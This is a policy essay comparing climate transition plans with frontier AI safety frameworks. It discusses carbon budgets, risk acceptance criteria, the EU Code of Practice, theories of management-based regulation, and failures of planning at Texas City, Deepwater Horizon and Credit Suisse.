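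| Warming limit | World's budget (billion tonnes) | Steelmaker's share (million tonnes) | Years to zero in a straight line |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1.5°C | 150 | 35 | 7 |
| 1.7°C | 525 | 121 | 24 |
| 2°C | 1,055 | 244 | 49 |

Someone also has to choose the odds of staying below the limit. Forster's budget of 130 billion tonnes for 1.5°C gives a 50% chance, as do the budgets for 1.7°C and 2°C. For an 83% chance of staying below 1.5°C, Climate Change Tracker's *Current Remaining Carbon Budget and Trajectory* (2026) gives a budget of 30 billion tonnes from the start of 2026, which the world has already used up. Both 1.5°C budgets are smaller than the uncertainty from methane and other emissions besides CO2. According to Forster, any of these budgets could be about 200 billion tonnes larger or smaller, depending on how far the world cuts those emissions.

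Dividing the budget by current emissions also raises a question of fairness, because it favours the companies that pollute most. Suppose two steelmakers each produce 5 million tonnes of steel a year, but one emits 10 million tonnes of CO2 and the other, with newer equipment, emits 5 million. Their combined share of the budget is 52 million tonnes. If the regulator divides it by current emissions, the dirtier company gets 35 million and the cleaner one 17 million, and both have seven years to reach zero. If the regulator divides it by steel output, each gets 26 million, which gives the dirtier company five years and the cleaner one ten. Both methods lead to the same warming. In the Shell case, the Dutch appeal court could not settle this question of how to divide the total among companies.

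Even the 1.5°C limit no longer means quite what it did in 2015. According to JPI Climate's *10 Years after the Paris Agreement* (2026), warming exceeds 1.5°C at some point in every scenario that researchers currently assess. The lowest peak is around 1.7°C, and the scenarios that return to 1.5°C by 2100 depend on removing large amounts of CO2 from the atmosphere.

The goal still constrains a plan despite this room for argument. If the steelmaker proposed to emit 10 million tonnes a year until 2060, its emissions would come to 340 million tonnes, which is too much under every row of the table. The shares also have to add up to the total, so a company that claims 50 million tonnes when an even division gives it 35 million has to explain which other companies should emit 15 million less.

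### What does a limit on risk look like?

The nearest equivalent in safety engineering is a risk acceptance criterion, a stated level of risk above which an activity may not go ahead. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum et al., 2026) gives the example of US aviation, where failures that would prevent an aircraft from continuing to fly and land safely should happen no more than once per billion flight hours, or about 114,000 years of continuous flying.

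No manufacturer can fly a new aircraft for a billion hours before selling it, so engineers show by calculation that the design meets the limit. Suppose an aircraft needs hydraulic power to land, and a hydraulic system fails once in 100,000 hours. With one system, the design falls far short of the limit. With two that fail independently, both will fail in the same hour about once in 10 billion hours, which meets it. The designer can therefore use the limit to see that the aircraft needs a second system, and the regulator can use it to decide what to check, mainly whether the two systems are independent.

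The number came from accident records. Airliners had a serious accident about once per million flight hours, and about a tenth of those accidents came from failures in the aircraft's systems. Regulators wanted new designs to do no worse, which meant at most one accident from system failures per 10 million flight hours. They assumed that an aircraft has about 100 possible failures of this kind and gave each an equal share of that limit, or one per billion flight hours. They used 100 because it was a convenient round number, so aviation's limit also depends on a somewhat arbitrary division.

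Other industries state their limits differently. Ziosi and colleagues report that in the UK nuclear industry, a risk of death above one in 10,000 per plant per year is "unacceptable" and one below one in a million is "broadly acceptable". Between the two, the operator must make the risk as low as reasonably practicable (ALARP). European transport regulators have used a comparative rule, which requires a new system to be no riskier than the best existing ones.

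Most of these limits cap a rate, so they can't be used up the way a carbon budget can. For example, an airline that doubles its flights can expect twice as many accidents and still comply.

### What does the EU leave to developers?

The EU's official rules on acceptable AI risk set no limit. Developers can show that they comply with the AI Act by following a voluntary Code of Practice. The European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter*, the part of the Code about severe risks, requires each developer that signs to write its own risk acceptance criteria. For each major risk, the developer must define tiers based on measurable model capabilities, including at least one tier that the model has not yet reached, and explain how using these tiers keeps the risk acceptable. It must also leave a safety margin in case its tests missed something, the model improves later or users get around the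 safeguards.

A developer that signs the Code is bound by its own criteria and may develop, release or use a model only if it finds the risks acceptable under them. Otherwise it must restrict or withhold the model, add safeguards and assess the risks again. When it releases a model, it sends the EU's AI Office a report explaining in detail its reasons for going ahead and the conditions under which they would no longer hold. Developers must also estimate when they will have a model that exceeds the highest tier they have reached. These estimates are the closest thing in the Code to the dated targets in a climate plan, but they are forecasts of when the danger will grow.

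Suppose one developer decides to withhold any model that makes a novice at least 50% more likely to produce a dangerous virus, and another sets the threshold at ten times more likely. The Code's text rules out neither threshold, so both developers could comply if the AI Office found their reasons good enough. The climate equivalent would be letting each steelmaker choose its own temperature limit.

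Developers have so far used this freedom to stay vague. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* scored 12 developers on how well they defined the risk they would tolerate, and none reached 25%. Their thresholds often depended on words such as "severe" or "acceptable", with no measurable condition. Some had weakened their commitments without clear justification.

Several developers also measured their risk against that of their competitors. Ziosi and colleagues describe this as measuring marginal risk, the extra risk a model adds relative to a baseline, and warn that total risk can rise unnoticed if the baseline keeps moving. For example, if developers accept any new model that is at most 10% riskier than the riskiest one on the market, ten successive releases could each meet that standard and still leave the riskiest model about 2.6 times as risky as the original (1.1^10 ≈ 2.6).

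### Why is there no common limit?

Researchers have suggested several forms for a limit. In the approach behind *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, a developer would state the largest risk it will accept as a probability and a severity. It would then translate this into paired conditions. If tests show a certain capability, safeguards must reach a certain strength, and work must pause if they cannot. Jackson and colleagues describe a different tradition of drawing red lines modelled on the treaties banning chemical and biological weapons. Some of the work Ziosi and colleagues review proposes that panels drawn from the public and other groups help set the limits. These proposals specify the form of a limit and who should set it, but not the number.

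A red line usually needs a number in practice, even though it appears to avoid one. If a law said that no model may help anyone build a biological weapon, no developer could be completely certain of complying. The regulator would have to decide whether 99% confidence was enough, or 99.99%, and the level it chose would be a risk acceptance criterion.

A common number is hard to set partly because AI has no equivalent of the accident record that regulators used to set aviation's limit. People also disagree about what the limit should cover, because deaths, financial losses and loss of control have no common unit. No authority covers all the developers. At the Seoul summit in 2024, 27 countries and the EU signed a statement on AI safety and 16 developers signed separate commitments, but the developers remained responsible for setting thresholds.

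Difficulty in measuring AI risk need not stop governments from setting a limit on it. EU environment ministers backed a 2°C limit on warming in 1996, more than a decade before scientists showed that they could convert such a limit into a CO2 budget. Governments could decide now that the yearly chance of an AI catastrophe killing a million people should stay below, say, one in 10,000. Nobody could yet verify that a developer was meeting its part of that limit. But developers would at least be arguing about the same number, and a developer that privately thought its own risk was one in 100 would find it harder to call that acceptable.

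### Do small risks add up as emissions do?

A limit for the whole industry would also have to be divided among developers. Carbon emissions can be divided this way because they add up across companies. Dividing a limit might make no sense for AI if the risk depends on the least careful developer, which economists call a weakest-link problem. When a ring of dikes protects an island, whether it floods depends on the lowest dike, and raising the others doesn't help.

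For independent accidents the arithmetic does not support this. Suppose that each of ten developers has a 0.1% chance of causing a catastrophe in a given year. The chance that at least one of them does so is:

1 − 0.999¹⁰ ≈ 1.0%

This is almost exactly ten times 0.1%, so small chances add up much as tonnes do. Now suppose that one developer has a 2% chance and the other nine have 0.01% each:

1 − 0.98 × 0.9999⁹ ≈ 2.1%

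If the nine careful developers shut down completely, the total would fall only to 2.0%. If the careless one halved its risk, the total would fall to 1.1%. The least careful developer dominates here only because it contributes nearly all of the risk. In the same way, one steelworks that emitted 2 million tonnes a year would dominate nine that emitted 10,000 tonnes each, but their emissions would still add up.

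Misuse is closer to a weakest-link problem, because attackers, like the ransomware gang in the earlier example, can switch to whichever model has the weakest safeguards.

The larger difference is that a single developer could cause the whole harm, while no single emitter could. If the steelmaker ignored its plan entirely and kept emitting for 25 years, it would warm the planet by about 0.0001°C, whereas a developer that ignored its safety framework could cause the catastrophe the law was meant to prevent. A developer therefore cannot argue, as emitters usually do, that its own contribution is too small to matter.

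Article 22 exempted companies with 1,000 employees or fewer, which did little harm to the climate because most small companies emit little. But a developer with 200 employees might have one of the most dangerous models in the world, so an AI law should cover companies based on what their models can do.

It also favours a limit that applies to each developer separately, like aviation's limit for each type of failure. Such a limit could be the same for everyone, which would avoid most of the argument over fair shares. But the total risk would still grow with the number of developers. If each has a 0.1% chance of causing a catastrophe in a given year, ten developers together have about a 1.0% chance a year and a 22% chance of at least one catastrophe over 25 years. Twenty have about a 2.0% chance a year. To limit the total, a government would have to tighten the limit as more developers entered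 the market, and existing developers would almost certainly object that newcomers were using up their share.

### What can a plan be judged against instead?

Until governments set a limit, a supervisor could start by holding each developer to its own criteria. California's law partly does this. It allows fines of up to $1 million each time a developer violates its own framework, although *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* says it is legally unclear what counts as a violation. This approach catches broken commitments, but it also gives developers a reason to commit to very little.

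A supervisor could counter that by comparing the plan with those of other developers. The EU Code already requires frameworks to be at least "state-of-the-art". *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* found a median score of 18%, but a developer that copied the best existing practice on every point would score 54%. Requiring the best current practice would therefore demand a lot of most developers, but only things that at least one company has already promised. The comparison would not show whether the best practice is good enough, and a score of 54% against the standards of other high-risk industries suggests that it is not. The comparison would also need to use the best practice as of a fixed date, such as January 2027, so that developers could not lower the standard by all weakening their plans.

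Under the ALARP standard, a supervisor can also ask whether the developer rejected a precaution that would have reduced the risk at reasonable cost. Suppose a developer could delay a release by two months to fix a known weakness in its safeguards and decides not to. The supervisor can question that decision without knowing the total risk, as long as it knows that the fix would lower the risk and roughly what the delay would cost. However, an activity can remain extremely dangerous after its operator has taken every reasonable precaution. The UK nuclear industry therefore combines ALARP with an upper limit on risk, which AI lacks.

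With these tests, a supervisor could find that a developer had set vague criteria, broken them, fallen behind its competitors or rejected a cheap precaution. Any of these would be a good reason to send a plan back. But if a plan passed every test, the supervisor still could not say whether the public should have to bear the remaining risk, and for now the developer would make that decision.

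## If the risk is hard to measure, is the case for mandatory plans weaker or stronger?

According to the best-known theory of planning rules, difficulty in measuring a harm is a reason to require plans, because a government that can measure the harm usually has something better to require. The drawback is that a regulator that cannot measure AI risk will struggle to judge whether a developer's plan is good enough.

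### Three ways to regulate a company

A law can intervene when a company plans, when it acts, or when its actions affect other people. *Management-Based Regulation* (Coglianese and Lazer, 2003) names each approach. Suppose a factory uses a solvent that harms workers who breathe too much of it. Technology-based regulation would require the factory to install a particular ventilation system. Performance-based regulation would set a maximum level of solvent in the air and let the factory decide how to stay below it. Management-based regulation, which includes plan mandates, would require the factory to study how workers might breathe the solvent, write procedures to prevent this and, in most versions, follow them.

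The best choice depends largely on how much it costs the regulator to measure the harm, and on how similar the companies are and how stable their technology is. If measuring is cheap, performance-based regulation is attractive, because each company will look for the cheapest way to meet the standard. If the companies all run much the same equipment for decades, the regulator can find out what works and require it everywhere. Planning rules make most sense when the harm is costly to measure and the companies differ or keep changing, because the regulator then knows too little to write either of the other kinds of rule, while each company knows a lot about its own operations.

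Coglianese and Lazer give CO2 as their example of an output that is easy to assess, because a regulator can work out emissions from the fuel a company burns, as in the earlier diesel calculation.

By this reasoning, climate change is a fairly weak case for a plan mandate. A government that can measure a steelmaker's emissions can tax or cap them and leave the planning to the steelmaker, as the EU already does for large industrial sites through its carbon market. Supporters of Article 22 could answer that a carbon price acts on this year's emissions, while a transition plan also covers the furnaces a company will build in 2035, and that scope 3 emissions are much harder to measure. Those points are reasonable, but they support plans as an addition to a working system of measurement and pricing, and no such system exists for AI.

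Stavins and Miller's *Regulating Pollution Through Information Disclosure* summarises a later model with similar results. In that model, planning rules are more likely to be the cheapest option when companies vary a lot, when the risk is hard to measure, when other rules would require the regulator to gather a lot of information, and when people are unsure how large the risk is. The last condition fits AI well, because experts' estimates of its risks differ widely.

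Because AI risk is harder to measure than carbon emissions, plans for managing it are harder to check but also more necessary. Whether this makes the case for a mandate weaker or stronger depends on whether a regulator can judge a company's planning without measuring the result.

### How well does frontier AI fit the theory?

Coglianese and Crum applied the theory to AI in *Leashes, not guardrails* (2025). They argue that fixed rules, or guardrails, work when a regulator can predict the path a technology will take, but AI has too many uses and changes too fast for that. The harms are often too numerous, too hard to define or too hard for an outsider to monitor. They would rather have the law require companies to keep their AI systems on a leash, by looking for possible harms, writing procedures to reduce them, and watching the systems throughout development and use.

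One of Coglianese and Crum's examples is a self-driving test car that killed a pedestrian in Arizona in 2018. The software detected the woman 5.6 seconds before the crash but could not identify her as a pedestrian, and the human driver who should have been watching the road was allegedly watching television. Coglianese and Crum suggest that an outside review of the company's plan might have led to more testing at night.

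This example does not help the argument much, because regulators can count car crashes. After enough miles of driving, they could compare the car's record with that of human drivers and set a performance standard. Coglianese and Crum accept that performance tests can work for AI with a narrow, well-defined task, such as operating a car's brakes. Their argument is stronger for general-purpose models, which people use in too many ways to test them all, and even stronger for catastrophes that have not happened yet.

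Frontier developers are less varied than the companies Coglianese and Lazer had in mind. The two US chemical safety rules they discuss covered more than 25,000 and more than 15,000 facilities, from oil refineries to public waterworks. At most a few dozen developers train frontier models, and they use broadly similar methods. A regulator could get to know each of them quite well. The theory still applies because the developers' technology changes quickly. But a specific requirement could be practical wherever good practice is similar across developers, such as in protecting model weights from theft.

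Because there are few developers, a regulator could also afford a stricter mandate, under which it must approve each plan before the company can use it. Canada does this with fish processors' safety plans, while the US checks them only during inspections. Coglianese and Lazer attribute the difference to money, since the US food regulator had too few staff to read every plan in advance. An AI regulator with 20 plans to read should be able to do so.

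A legislator can require plans and also set specific rules. The US meat inspection service requires safety plans and also sets limits on salmonella. Coglianese and Crum would allow specific rules for well-understood dangers, such as requiring a chatbot to give crisis line details when a user asks for help with self-harm. The National Academies, which advise the US government on science, found that planning rules for dangerous industries usually come with narrower rules about particular hazards.

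### When will a company plan, and when will it act on the plan?

Coglianese and Lazer model a company's decision in two stages. First it decides whether to plan, which costs *C*. Planning reveals how much the company would gain or lose by carrying out the plan, an amount they call *M*. Then the company decides whether to carry it out. The law can impose an expected penalty *P*₁ for not planning and another, *P*₂, for planning and then not acting. (An expected penalty is the size of the penalty multiplied by the chance of having to pay it.)

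Without any penalties, the company plans if it expects to gain more than *C*, and acts if *M* turns out to be positive. In Coglianese and Lazer's example, a company thinks there is a 10% chance that planning will reveal a way to save $1 million and a 90% chance that it will reveal nothing worth doing. The expected gain is:

0.10 × $1,000,000 = $100,000

The company will therefore plan if planning costs less than $100,000. If it finds the saving, it will act on it without any law.

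Now suppose there is also a 10% chance that planning will reveal something that benefits only the public, and that the regulator will make the company spend $2 million on it. The expected gain becomes:

0.10 × $1,000,000 − 0.10 × $2,000,000 = −$100,000

The company is now better off not planning, even if planning is free. If planning costs $50,000, the company will plan only if the expected penalty for not planning exceeds $150,000. A law that forced companies to act on whatever they found, but did not require them to look, could leave the public worse off than no law.

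The model gives four possible situations, depending on whether each stage pays for itself.

| Does planning pay? | Does acting on the plan pay? | What the law must enforce | Example |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Yes | Yes | Nothing | Companies that join the EU's voluntary environmental management scheme |
| No | Yes | Planning | Factories that would save money by using fewer toxic chemicals but have never looked into it |
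| Yes | No | Action, with enough openness to stop companies hiding what they find | A company that looks for savings and finds a costly way to cut pollution |
| No | No | Planning and action | Food companies, because people can seldom trace an illness to one plant |

Coglianese and Lazer think the situation in the last row is probably the most common. It also seems to fit safety measures that delay an AI product.

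Suppose a developer has a new model ready that will earn $5 million in profit for each day it is on sale. A thorough safety test would cost $10 million. There is a 20% chance that the test would reveal a weakness that takes 60 days to fix, and competitors would take the sales lost during those 60 days for good. The delay would therefore cost $300 million. Fixing the weakness might save the developer $50 million in expected lawsuits and lost customers, and might save the public far more. For the developer, *M* is:

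$50 million − $300 million = −$250 million

With no law, the developer would release the model whatever the test showed, so it has no reason to pay for the test. If the law made it fix any weakness it found, testing would look even worse:

$10 million + 0.20 × $250 million = $60 million in expected costs

The developer will run the test only if the expected penalty for skipping it is more than $60 million, and will fix the weakness only if the expected penalty for leaving it unfixed is more than $250 million.

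California's maximum fine of $1 million per violation is much too small to change either decision by itself. At Article 22's 5% of turnover, the maximum fine for a developer with $20 billion in turnover would be at least $1 billion. That would be enough to change both decisions if the developer expected at least a 6% chance of paying it for skipping the test and at least a 25% chance for ignoring the result. The real chances would probably be lower, because regulators seldom impose the maximum. But this example leaves out other reasons developers have to test, such as pressure from staff and the fear that an accident would bring stricter laws.

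The developer can also pay for a cheap test that is unlikely to find anything, write a plan around that test, and follow the plan faithfully, an option the simple model leaves out. Large penalties do not help and may make this option more tempting. The people who know most about hidden hazards often have the strongest reasons not to disclose them. Coglianese and Lazer see the same danger in food safety, where a company gains little by listing a hazard that inspectors would never have spotted and that would be expensive to fix.

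### Can a regulator tell a good plan from a bad one?

The case for planning rules holds only if the regulator can judge how well a company has planned and whether it has done what it planned. Coglianese and Lazer write that when the plan is against the company's interests, the regulator needs access to the company's data, the technical skill to decide whether the plan fits the data, and a way to check what the company does afterwards. They also warn that a regulator that knows too little to set other rules may know too little to recognise good management.

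The early years of US food safety planning support the warning. From the late 1990s, a system called HACCP (hazard analysis and critical control points) required meat, poultry and fish companies to identify the points in their process where contamination could occur, set a limit for each point, such as a minimum cooking temperature, and keep records. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) inspected fish processors once a year, but about half the time the production line it had chosen to inspect was not running, so inspectors could only read the paperwork. Three years after the rule began, most fish processors' plans still did not comply.

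The Department of Agriculture had inspectors in every meat and poultry plant all the time, and the results were still poor. In-depth reviews of 47 plants in 2000 and 2001 found significant violations at 44 of them. At 42, the hazard analysis was incomplete, which means the company had not thought of everything that could go wrong. The regular inspectors could see whether a plant followed its plan, but they lacked the expertise to judge whether the plan was any good. Officials in the two largest inspection offices thought they would need up to five more years to review all the plans in their areas.

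An AI regulator would have far fewer companies to inspect but much harder questions to answer. It could check some useful things quite easily, such as whether a developer had tested a model before release, how many people worked on the tests and for how long, who had the power to stop the release, and whether the decision matched the developer's own criteria. Coglianese and Lazer think that evidence of effort, such as hiring trained people and studying the causes of hazards, may be enough when it is in the company's interest to act on the plan.

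It is harder to tell whether the tests would have revealed a dangerous ability if the model had one. The regulator needs people who could have designed the tests themselves, along with access to the model and to the results that the developer left out of its report. Such people are scarce, and developers can pay them much more than a government can. Private auditors could fill some of the gap, but an auditor chosen and paid by the company has a reason to be lenient. *Leashes, not guardrails* also warns that, without continuing oversight, companies may just "go through the motions" of planning.

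Regulators can verify equipment more easily than everyday behavior. Coglianese and Lazer note that an inspector can check for new refrigeration equipment with an occasional visit, but must be present almost constantly to make sure that workers keep surfaces clean. By the same reasoning, an AI regulator could confirm in one visit that a developer stores its model weights on separate, locked-down machines. To check that staff never copy the weights elsewhere, the regulator would need continuous logs and a way to tell whether anyone had altered them. Coglianese and Lazer suggest safeguarding company records by punishing falsification, protecting whistleblowers and measuring some of the data independently.

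AI therefore only partly meets the theory's condition. A regulator with a modest staff could make companies write plans and keep the more visible promises in them. It could judge the quality of the testing only if it hired or borrowed specialists and had the right to examine unreleased models. Without that expertise and access, a law requiring plans would mostly require companies to produce paperwork.

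### Have planning laws reduced harm?

The best evidence comes from the regulation of toxic chemicals. Massachusetts passed its planning law in 1989, after residents of the town of Woburn blamed a cluster of childhood leukaemia cases on toxic contamination. According to Coglianese and Nash (2006), in *Management-Based Strategies*, campaigners wanted to ban or phase out many chemicals, and industry agreed to planning as a compromise. Factories had to study how they used toxic chemicals, write a plan for using less, and have a state-authorised planner certify it. They did not have to carry out the plan, but about 80% of the facilities in one survey reported carrying out at least some of the projects they had identified, presumably because many saved money.

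The state claimed partial credit for a 41% fall in the use of toxic chemicals between 1990 and 1999 and an even larger fall in emissions. But many other New England states also did better than the national average, including some without a comparable law. To find out whether such laws make a difference, a researcher needs to compare factories that had to plan with similar factories that did not.

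Bennear (2007), in *Are management-based regulations effective?*, could do this because 14 states adopted planning laws for toxic chemicals in the 1990s and the rest did not. The study followed just over 31,000 manufacturing plants and compared changes in their reported releases of toxic chemicals. Releases fell more at plants that had to plan, and those plants were also more likely to act to reduce pollution at its source. Coglianese and Nash, in *Management-Based Strategies for Improving Private Sector Environmental Performance*, cite an earlier version of the research, which found an extra reduction of nearly 60,000 pounds (about 27 tonnes) compared with similar facilities.

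The data may overstate the fall in pollution. Factories have to report a chemical only if they use more than a certain amount, so a factory that drops just below the threshold disappears from the figures even though it still pollutes. Stavins and Miller report that this could account for up to 40% of the apparent fall in releases in Massachusetts. Bennear's result is not necessarily wrong by the same proportion, since factories in other states faced reporting thresholds too. But even when pollution can be measured in pounds, a law can reduce the amount companies report by more than it reduces the amount they release.

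In food safety, the FDA adopted a rule in 2001 that extended HACCP to fruit and vegetable juice. Minor and Parrett (2017), in *The economic impact of the Food and Drug Administration’s Final Juice HACCP*, estimated the rule's effect by applying a method called difference-in-differences to government records of illness from 1998 to 2008. They compared the change in illnesses from juice with the change over the same period in a group of illnesses the rule did not affect. If illnesses from juice fell by more, the rule is the likely reason for the extra fall. They estimated that the rule prevented between 462 and 508 illnesses a year, and that its benefits compared well with its costs.

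Much of the benefit, however, could have come from a performance standard rather than from the plans. As the trade magazine Just Food reported when the rule came out, juice makers also had to reduce the most resistant germs in their product 100,000-fold, which in practice often means pasteurising it. The plans may have served mainly to make sure that companies met this standard every day.

Results elsewhere are mixed. In a survey of 3,200 factories, those required by customers to adopt an environmental management system reported more progress on energy use, recycling and spills than factories without one, but the two groups did not differ significantly in other areas. A voluntary US programme for metal finishers had at best a limited effect, because many of the improvements it advertised had happened before it began. Coglianese and Nash conclude that such approaches deserve wider use but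 are too unreliable to be the main way to protect the environment. Many of the specialists they consulted doubted that planning alone would persuade companies to make large investments or change their business strategy. This is worrying for AI, where the most important safety decision may be to delay or cancel a profitable model.

All of these studies counted things that happen often. *Designing Safety Regulations for High-Hazard Industries* (The Regulatory Review, 2017), which summarises the National Academies' work, acknowledges that it is much harder to judge plans against rare disasters. Suppose an industry has a disaster once every ten years on average, and a planning law halves the rate. The chance of ten years without a disaster is about 37% without the law and about 61% with it. Whether a disaster happens in a given decade is therefore weak evidence about whether the law works. The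 alternative is to look closely at individual disasters that happened despite a plan.

### Chemical plants after Bhopal

In 1984 a gas leak at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. More than a dozen accidents in the US during the 1980s could have been similarly disastrous, and Congress responded in 1990 by requiring planning. The Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) then required plants to analyse what could go wrong in each process, write operating procedures and certify them every year, and audit themselves every three years. The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) required plans to protect the public nearby, including scenarios for a catastrophic release.

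Coglianese and Lazer report general agreement that the rules improved safety practices. They also cite a 40% drop in the chemical industry's damage claims between 1987 and 1997. The drop is weak evidence that the rules worked, because OSHA's took effect only in the middle of that period and the EPA's came out near its end.

In March 2005 an explosion at BP's refinery in Texas City killed 15 workers and injured 180. During a start-up, operators overfilled a tower with flammable liquid. The liquid overflowed into an old vent stack that opened to the air, and the vapour caught fire. The people who died were in or near temporary office trailers that the company had placed close to the unit. The US Chemical Safety Board, which investigates such accidents, reported in 2007 that the refinery had carried out the hazard analyses OSHA required, but that they left out the sequence of events that led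 to the fire.

The company had plenty of warning. The same stack had released flammable vapour several times in the previous decade, and operators had often let the liquid in the tower rise too high during earlier start-ups. OSHA could also have noticed the problems, but the Board found that in ten years the agency had carried out only nine planned inspections of the most thorough kind under the rule, none of them at a refinery. The Board's chair said that enforcing the existing rules would probably have prevented the explosion.

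In 2013 a fertiliser depot in the town of West, Texas, burned and exploded, killing 15 people. The depot had filed a risk management plan with the EPA, but the plan dealt with leaks of ammonia, which was on the agency's list of dangerous substances. The explosion came from ammonium nitrate, which the EPA had left off its list and the company had left out of its plan, although a cargo of it had killed more than 500 people in Texas City in 1947. An AI law that lists the risks a plan must cover could fail in the same way, so it should also require developers to look for risks that are not on the list.

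### BP's oil spill plan

Since 1990, US law has required offshore oil companies to plan for the worst spill they could cause. The federal government approved BP's plan for the Gulf of Mexico in 2009. On 20 April 2010 a blowout on the Deepwater Horizon drilling rig killed 11 people, and oil flowed from the well for 87 days.

The plan was of some use, because BP already had contracts with spill response companies, which began sending vessels almost at once. But BP had claimed that its contractors could recover nearly 500,000 barrels of oil a day. The government later estimated that skimming vessels collected about 3% of the roughly 4.9 million barrels released, or about 150,000 barrels over the whole spill. The plan also did little to prepare BP to stop the flow at its source. According to the presidential commission that reported on the disaster in 2011, BP had no tested way of stopping a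 blowout in deep water except by drilling a relief well, which takes months. Engineers had to design and test other methods while the oil was flowing.

A careful reader could have spotted errors in the plan. It discussed protecting sea lions, sea otters and walruses, none of which live in the Gulf of Mexico, because someone had copied the material from a government website without checking whether it applied. It also named a wildlife expert who had died several years earlier. The commission found that the government had approved the plan anyway.

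The larger gap was foreseeable too. In 1979 Ixtoc I, a Mexican well in much shallower water in the same gulf, blew out and spilled oil for more than nine months. BP and the regulator had good reason to ask what would happen if a well kept flowing.

### Credit Suisse

After the 2008 financial crisis, Switzerland made its largest banks prepare for their own failure. Credit Suisse had to write a recovery plan for getting through a crisis and an emergency plan for keeping its Swiss accounts and payments running. The Swiss financial regulator, FINMA, wrote a resolution plan for rescuing or winding up the whole bank with investors bearing the losses.

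In March 2023 customers were withdrawing money from Credit Suisse so fast that the bank was about to fail. FINMA, the Swiss financial regulator, had a resolution plan ready that would have wiped out the shareholders and converted more than 50 billion Swiss francs of bonds into new capital. The authorities instead arranged for UBS, a rival bank, to buy Credit Suisse, with public guarantees and very large central bank loans. The finance minister, Karin Keller-Sutter, said that following the emergency plan to the letter would probably have caused an international financial crisis.

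The Financial Stability Board, which coordinates financial regulators internationally, reviewed the case in October 2023 and judged the plan more favorably. It concluded that years of preparation had given the Swiss authorities a workable alternative to the takeover. But it also found that Switzerland had no permanent law allowing the state to back large emergency loans to a bank in resolution, and that converting bonds into shares raised unresolved questions under US securities law.

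The lack of a loan guarantee was publicly known. The Board had published guidance on this kind of funding in 2016, and the Swiss government had announced the outline of a scheme in March 2022 but not yet put it into law. A Swiss parliamentary inquiry criticised the delay in its 2024 report. But nobody could know whether customers would trust the bank again after such a rescue, because no bank of that size had been through one. The authorities had a detailed plan that they had never been able to test, and when the crisis came they chose not to rely on it.

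### What would better checking have caught?

These cases give a biased picture, because inquiries follow disasters, not explosions that a good hazard analysis prevented. They still show how plans fail. In most of them, people could have found the main weakness beforehand without measuring the risk. For example, anyone could have seen that BP's plan described the wrong animals, or asked for a demonstration of the equipment meant to stop the oil, without knowing the probability of a blowout.

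An AI regulator could make similar checks. If a developer says it can withdraw a dangerous model within an hour, the regulator can pick a day and ask it to practise, using a test version if customers depend on the real one. If a plan relies on safeguards against misuse, outside specialists can try to get around them. If it relies on a team of 30 people watching for suspicious use, the regulator can check whether the team has 30 people and what they did last week. Such checks cost little compared with the amounts at stake, and they would make it harder for a developer to save money by writing an undemanding plan.

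They work less well for loss of control. Vapour releases preceded the Texas City refinery explosion, and the Ixtoc blowout preceded Deepwater Horizon, but no AI system has yet escaped human control on a scale that would show which parts of a plan matter most. A regulator would have to rely on experiments and minor incidents, so developers should have to report near misses as well as accidents. Even then, parts of the plan would be untested in practice, like the plan for Credit Suisse, which experts had studied in detail but nobody had ever used.

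## Is the aim to end the activity or to continue it safely?

A regulator has to know what a plan should achieve before it can check the plan. Under Article 22, the goal was climate neutrality by 2050, so a company's emissions targets had to fall over time. Safety frameworks have no such end point, because developers intend to keep building more capable models and most governments want them to. The aim is to keep the risk acceptable for as long as development continues.

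Suppose a steelmaker plans to cut its emissions from 10 million tonnes to zero in five equal steps, and each new generation of an AI developer's models could do twice as much harm in the wrong hands as the one before. To keep the risk constant, the developer has to halve the share of harmful requests that get past its safeguards each time.

| Step | Steelmaker's emissions (million tonnes) | Harm the model could do without safeguards | Share of harmful requests that get through | Remaining risk |
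| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Start | 10 | 100 | 1 in 100 | 1 |
| 1 | 8 | 200 | 1 in 200 | 1 |
| 2 | 6 | 400 | 1 in 400 | 1 |
| 3 | 4 | 800 | 1 in 800 | 1 |
| 4 | 2 | 1,600 | 1 in 1,600 | 1 |
| 5 | 0 | 3,200 | 1 in 3,200 | 1 |

The steelmaker makes visible progress and then finishes. The developer has to make its safeguards 32 times as good over five generations, still has no fall in risk to report, and must then start work on the sixth. The doubling rate is invented, but the developer faces this problem whenever greater capability adds to the danger.

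### Power companies, oil companies and residual emissions

A company can sometimes end its emissions without ending its business. A power company that generates 10 terawatt-hours of electricity a year from coal emits roughly 9 million tonnes of CO2. If it replaces the coal plants with wind farms, plus storage or backup for calm days, it can sell the same electricity with almost no emissions.

An oil producer can't eliminate most of the emissions from its oil while selling the same amount. Suppose it pumps 500,000 barrels a day, or about 183 million a year. Burning a barrel releases around 0.43 tonnes of CO2, so its customers emit about 78 million tonnes a year. Its own pumping and processing adds perhaps 20 kg per barrel, or 3.7 million tonnes. If it stopped every leak and ran all its platforms on clean electricity, it would remove less than 5% of the total. To remove much more, it would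 have to sell less oil, because carbon capture is still an immature technology and nobody can fit it to millions of cars.

The Danish company Ørsted replaced most of its coal with wind and biomass, and closed its last coal-fired power station in 2024. It also used to own oil and gas fields, which it sold to the chemicals group Ineos in 2017. The sale removed the fields' emissions from Ørsted's accounts, but Ineos continued to produce oil and gas from them.

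Even at net zero, some emissions continue. Cement makers heat limestone until it splits into lime and CO2, and every 100 kg of limestone gives 56 kg of lime and 44 kg of CO2. Clinker, the main ingredient of cement, is about 65% lime, so making a tonne of it releases:

0.65 × 44/56 ≈ 0.51 tonnes of CO2

Residual emissions are those that remain after a company has made every feasible cut. Cement making produces them because heating limestone releases carbon dioxide, even in a kiln that runs on clean electricity. Cattle, fertiliser and long flights also produce them. Reaching net zero requires balancing these emissions with removals, such as growing forests or storing carbon dioxide underground.

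The Science Based Targets initiative, a nonprofit that checks companies' climate targets, generally requires a company to cut emissions by at least 90% before it can count removals against the rest. A steelmaker that emits 10 million tonnes a year could therefore keep emitting up to 1 million, but it would have to pay to remove that amount every year for as long as it emitted. If it relied on forests, someone would also have to look after them, because they release their carbon if they burn. So a climate plan contains a permanent duty, but that duty covers at most about a tenth of the company's original emissions, while an AI developer's whole duty is permanent.

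### How governments phased out CFCs

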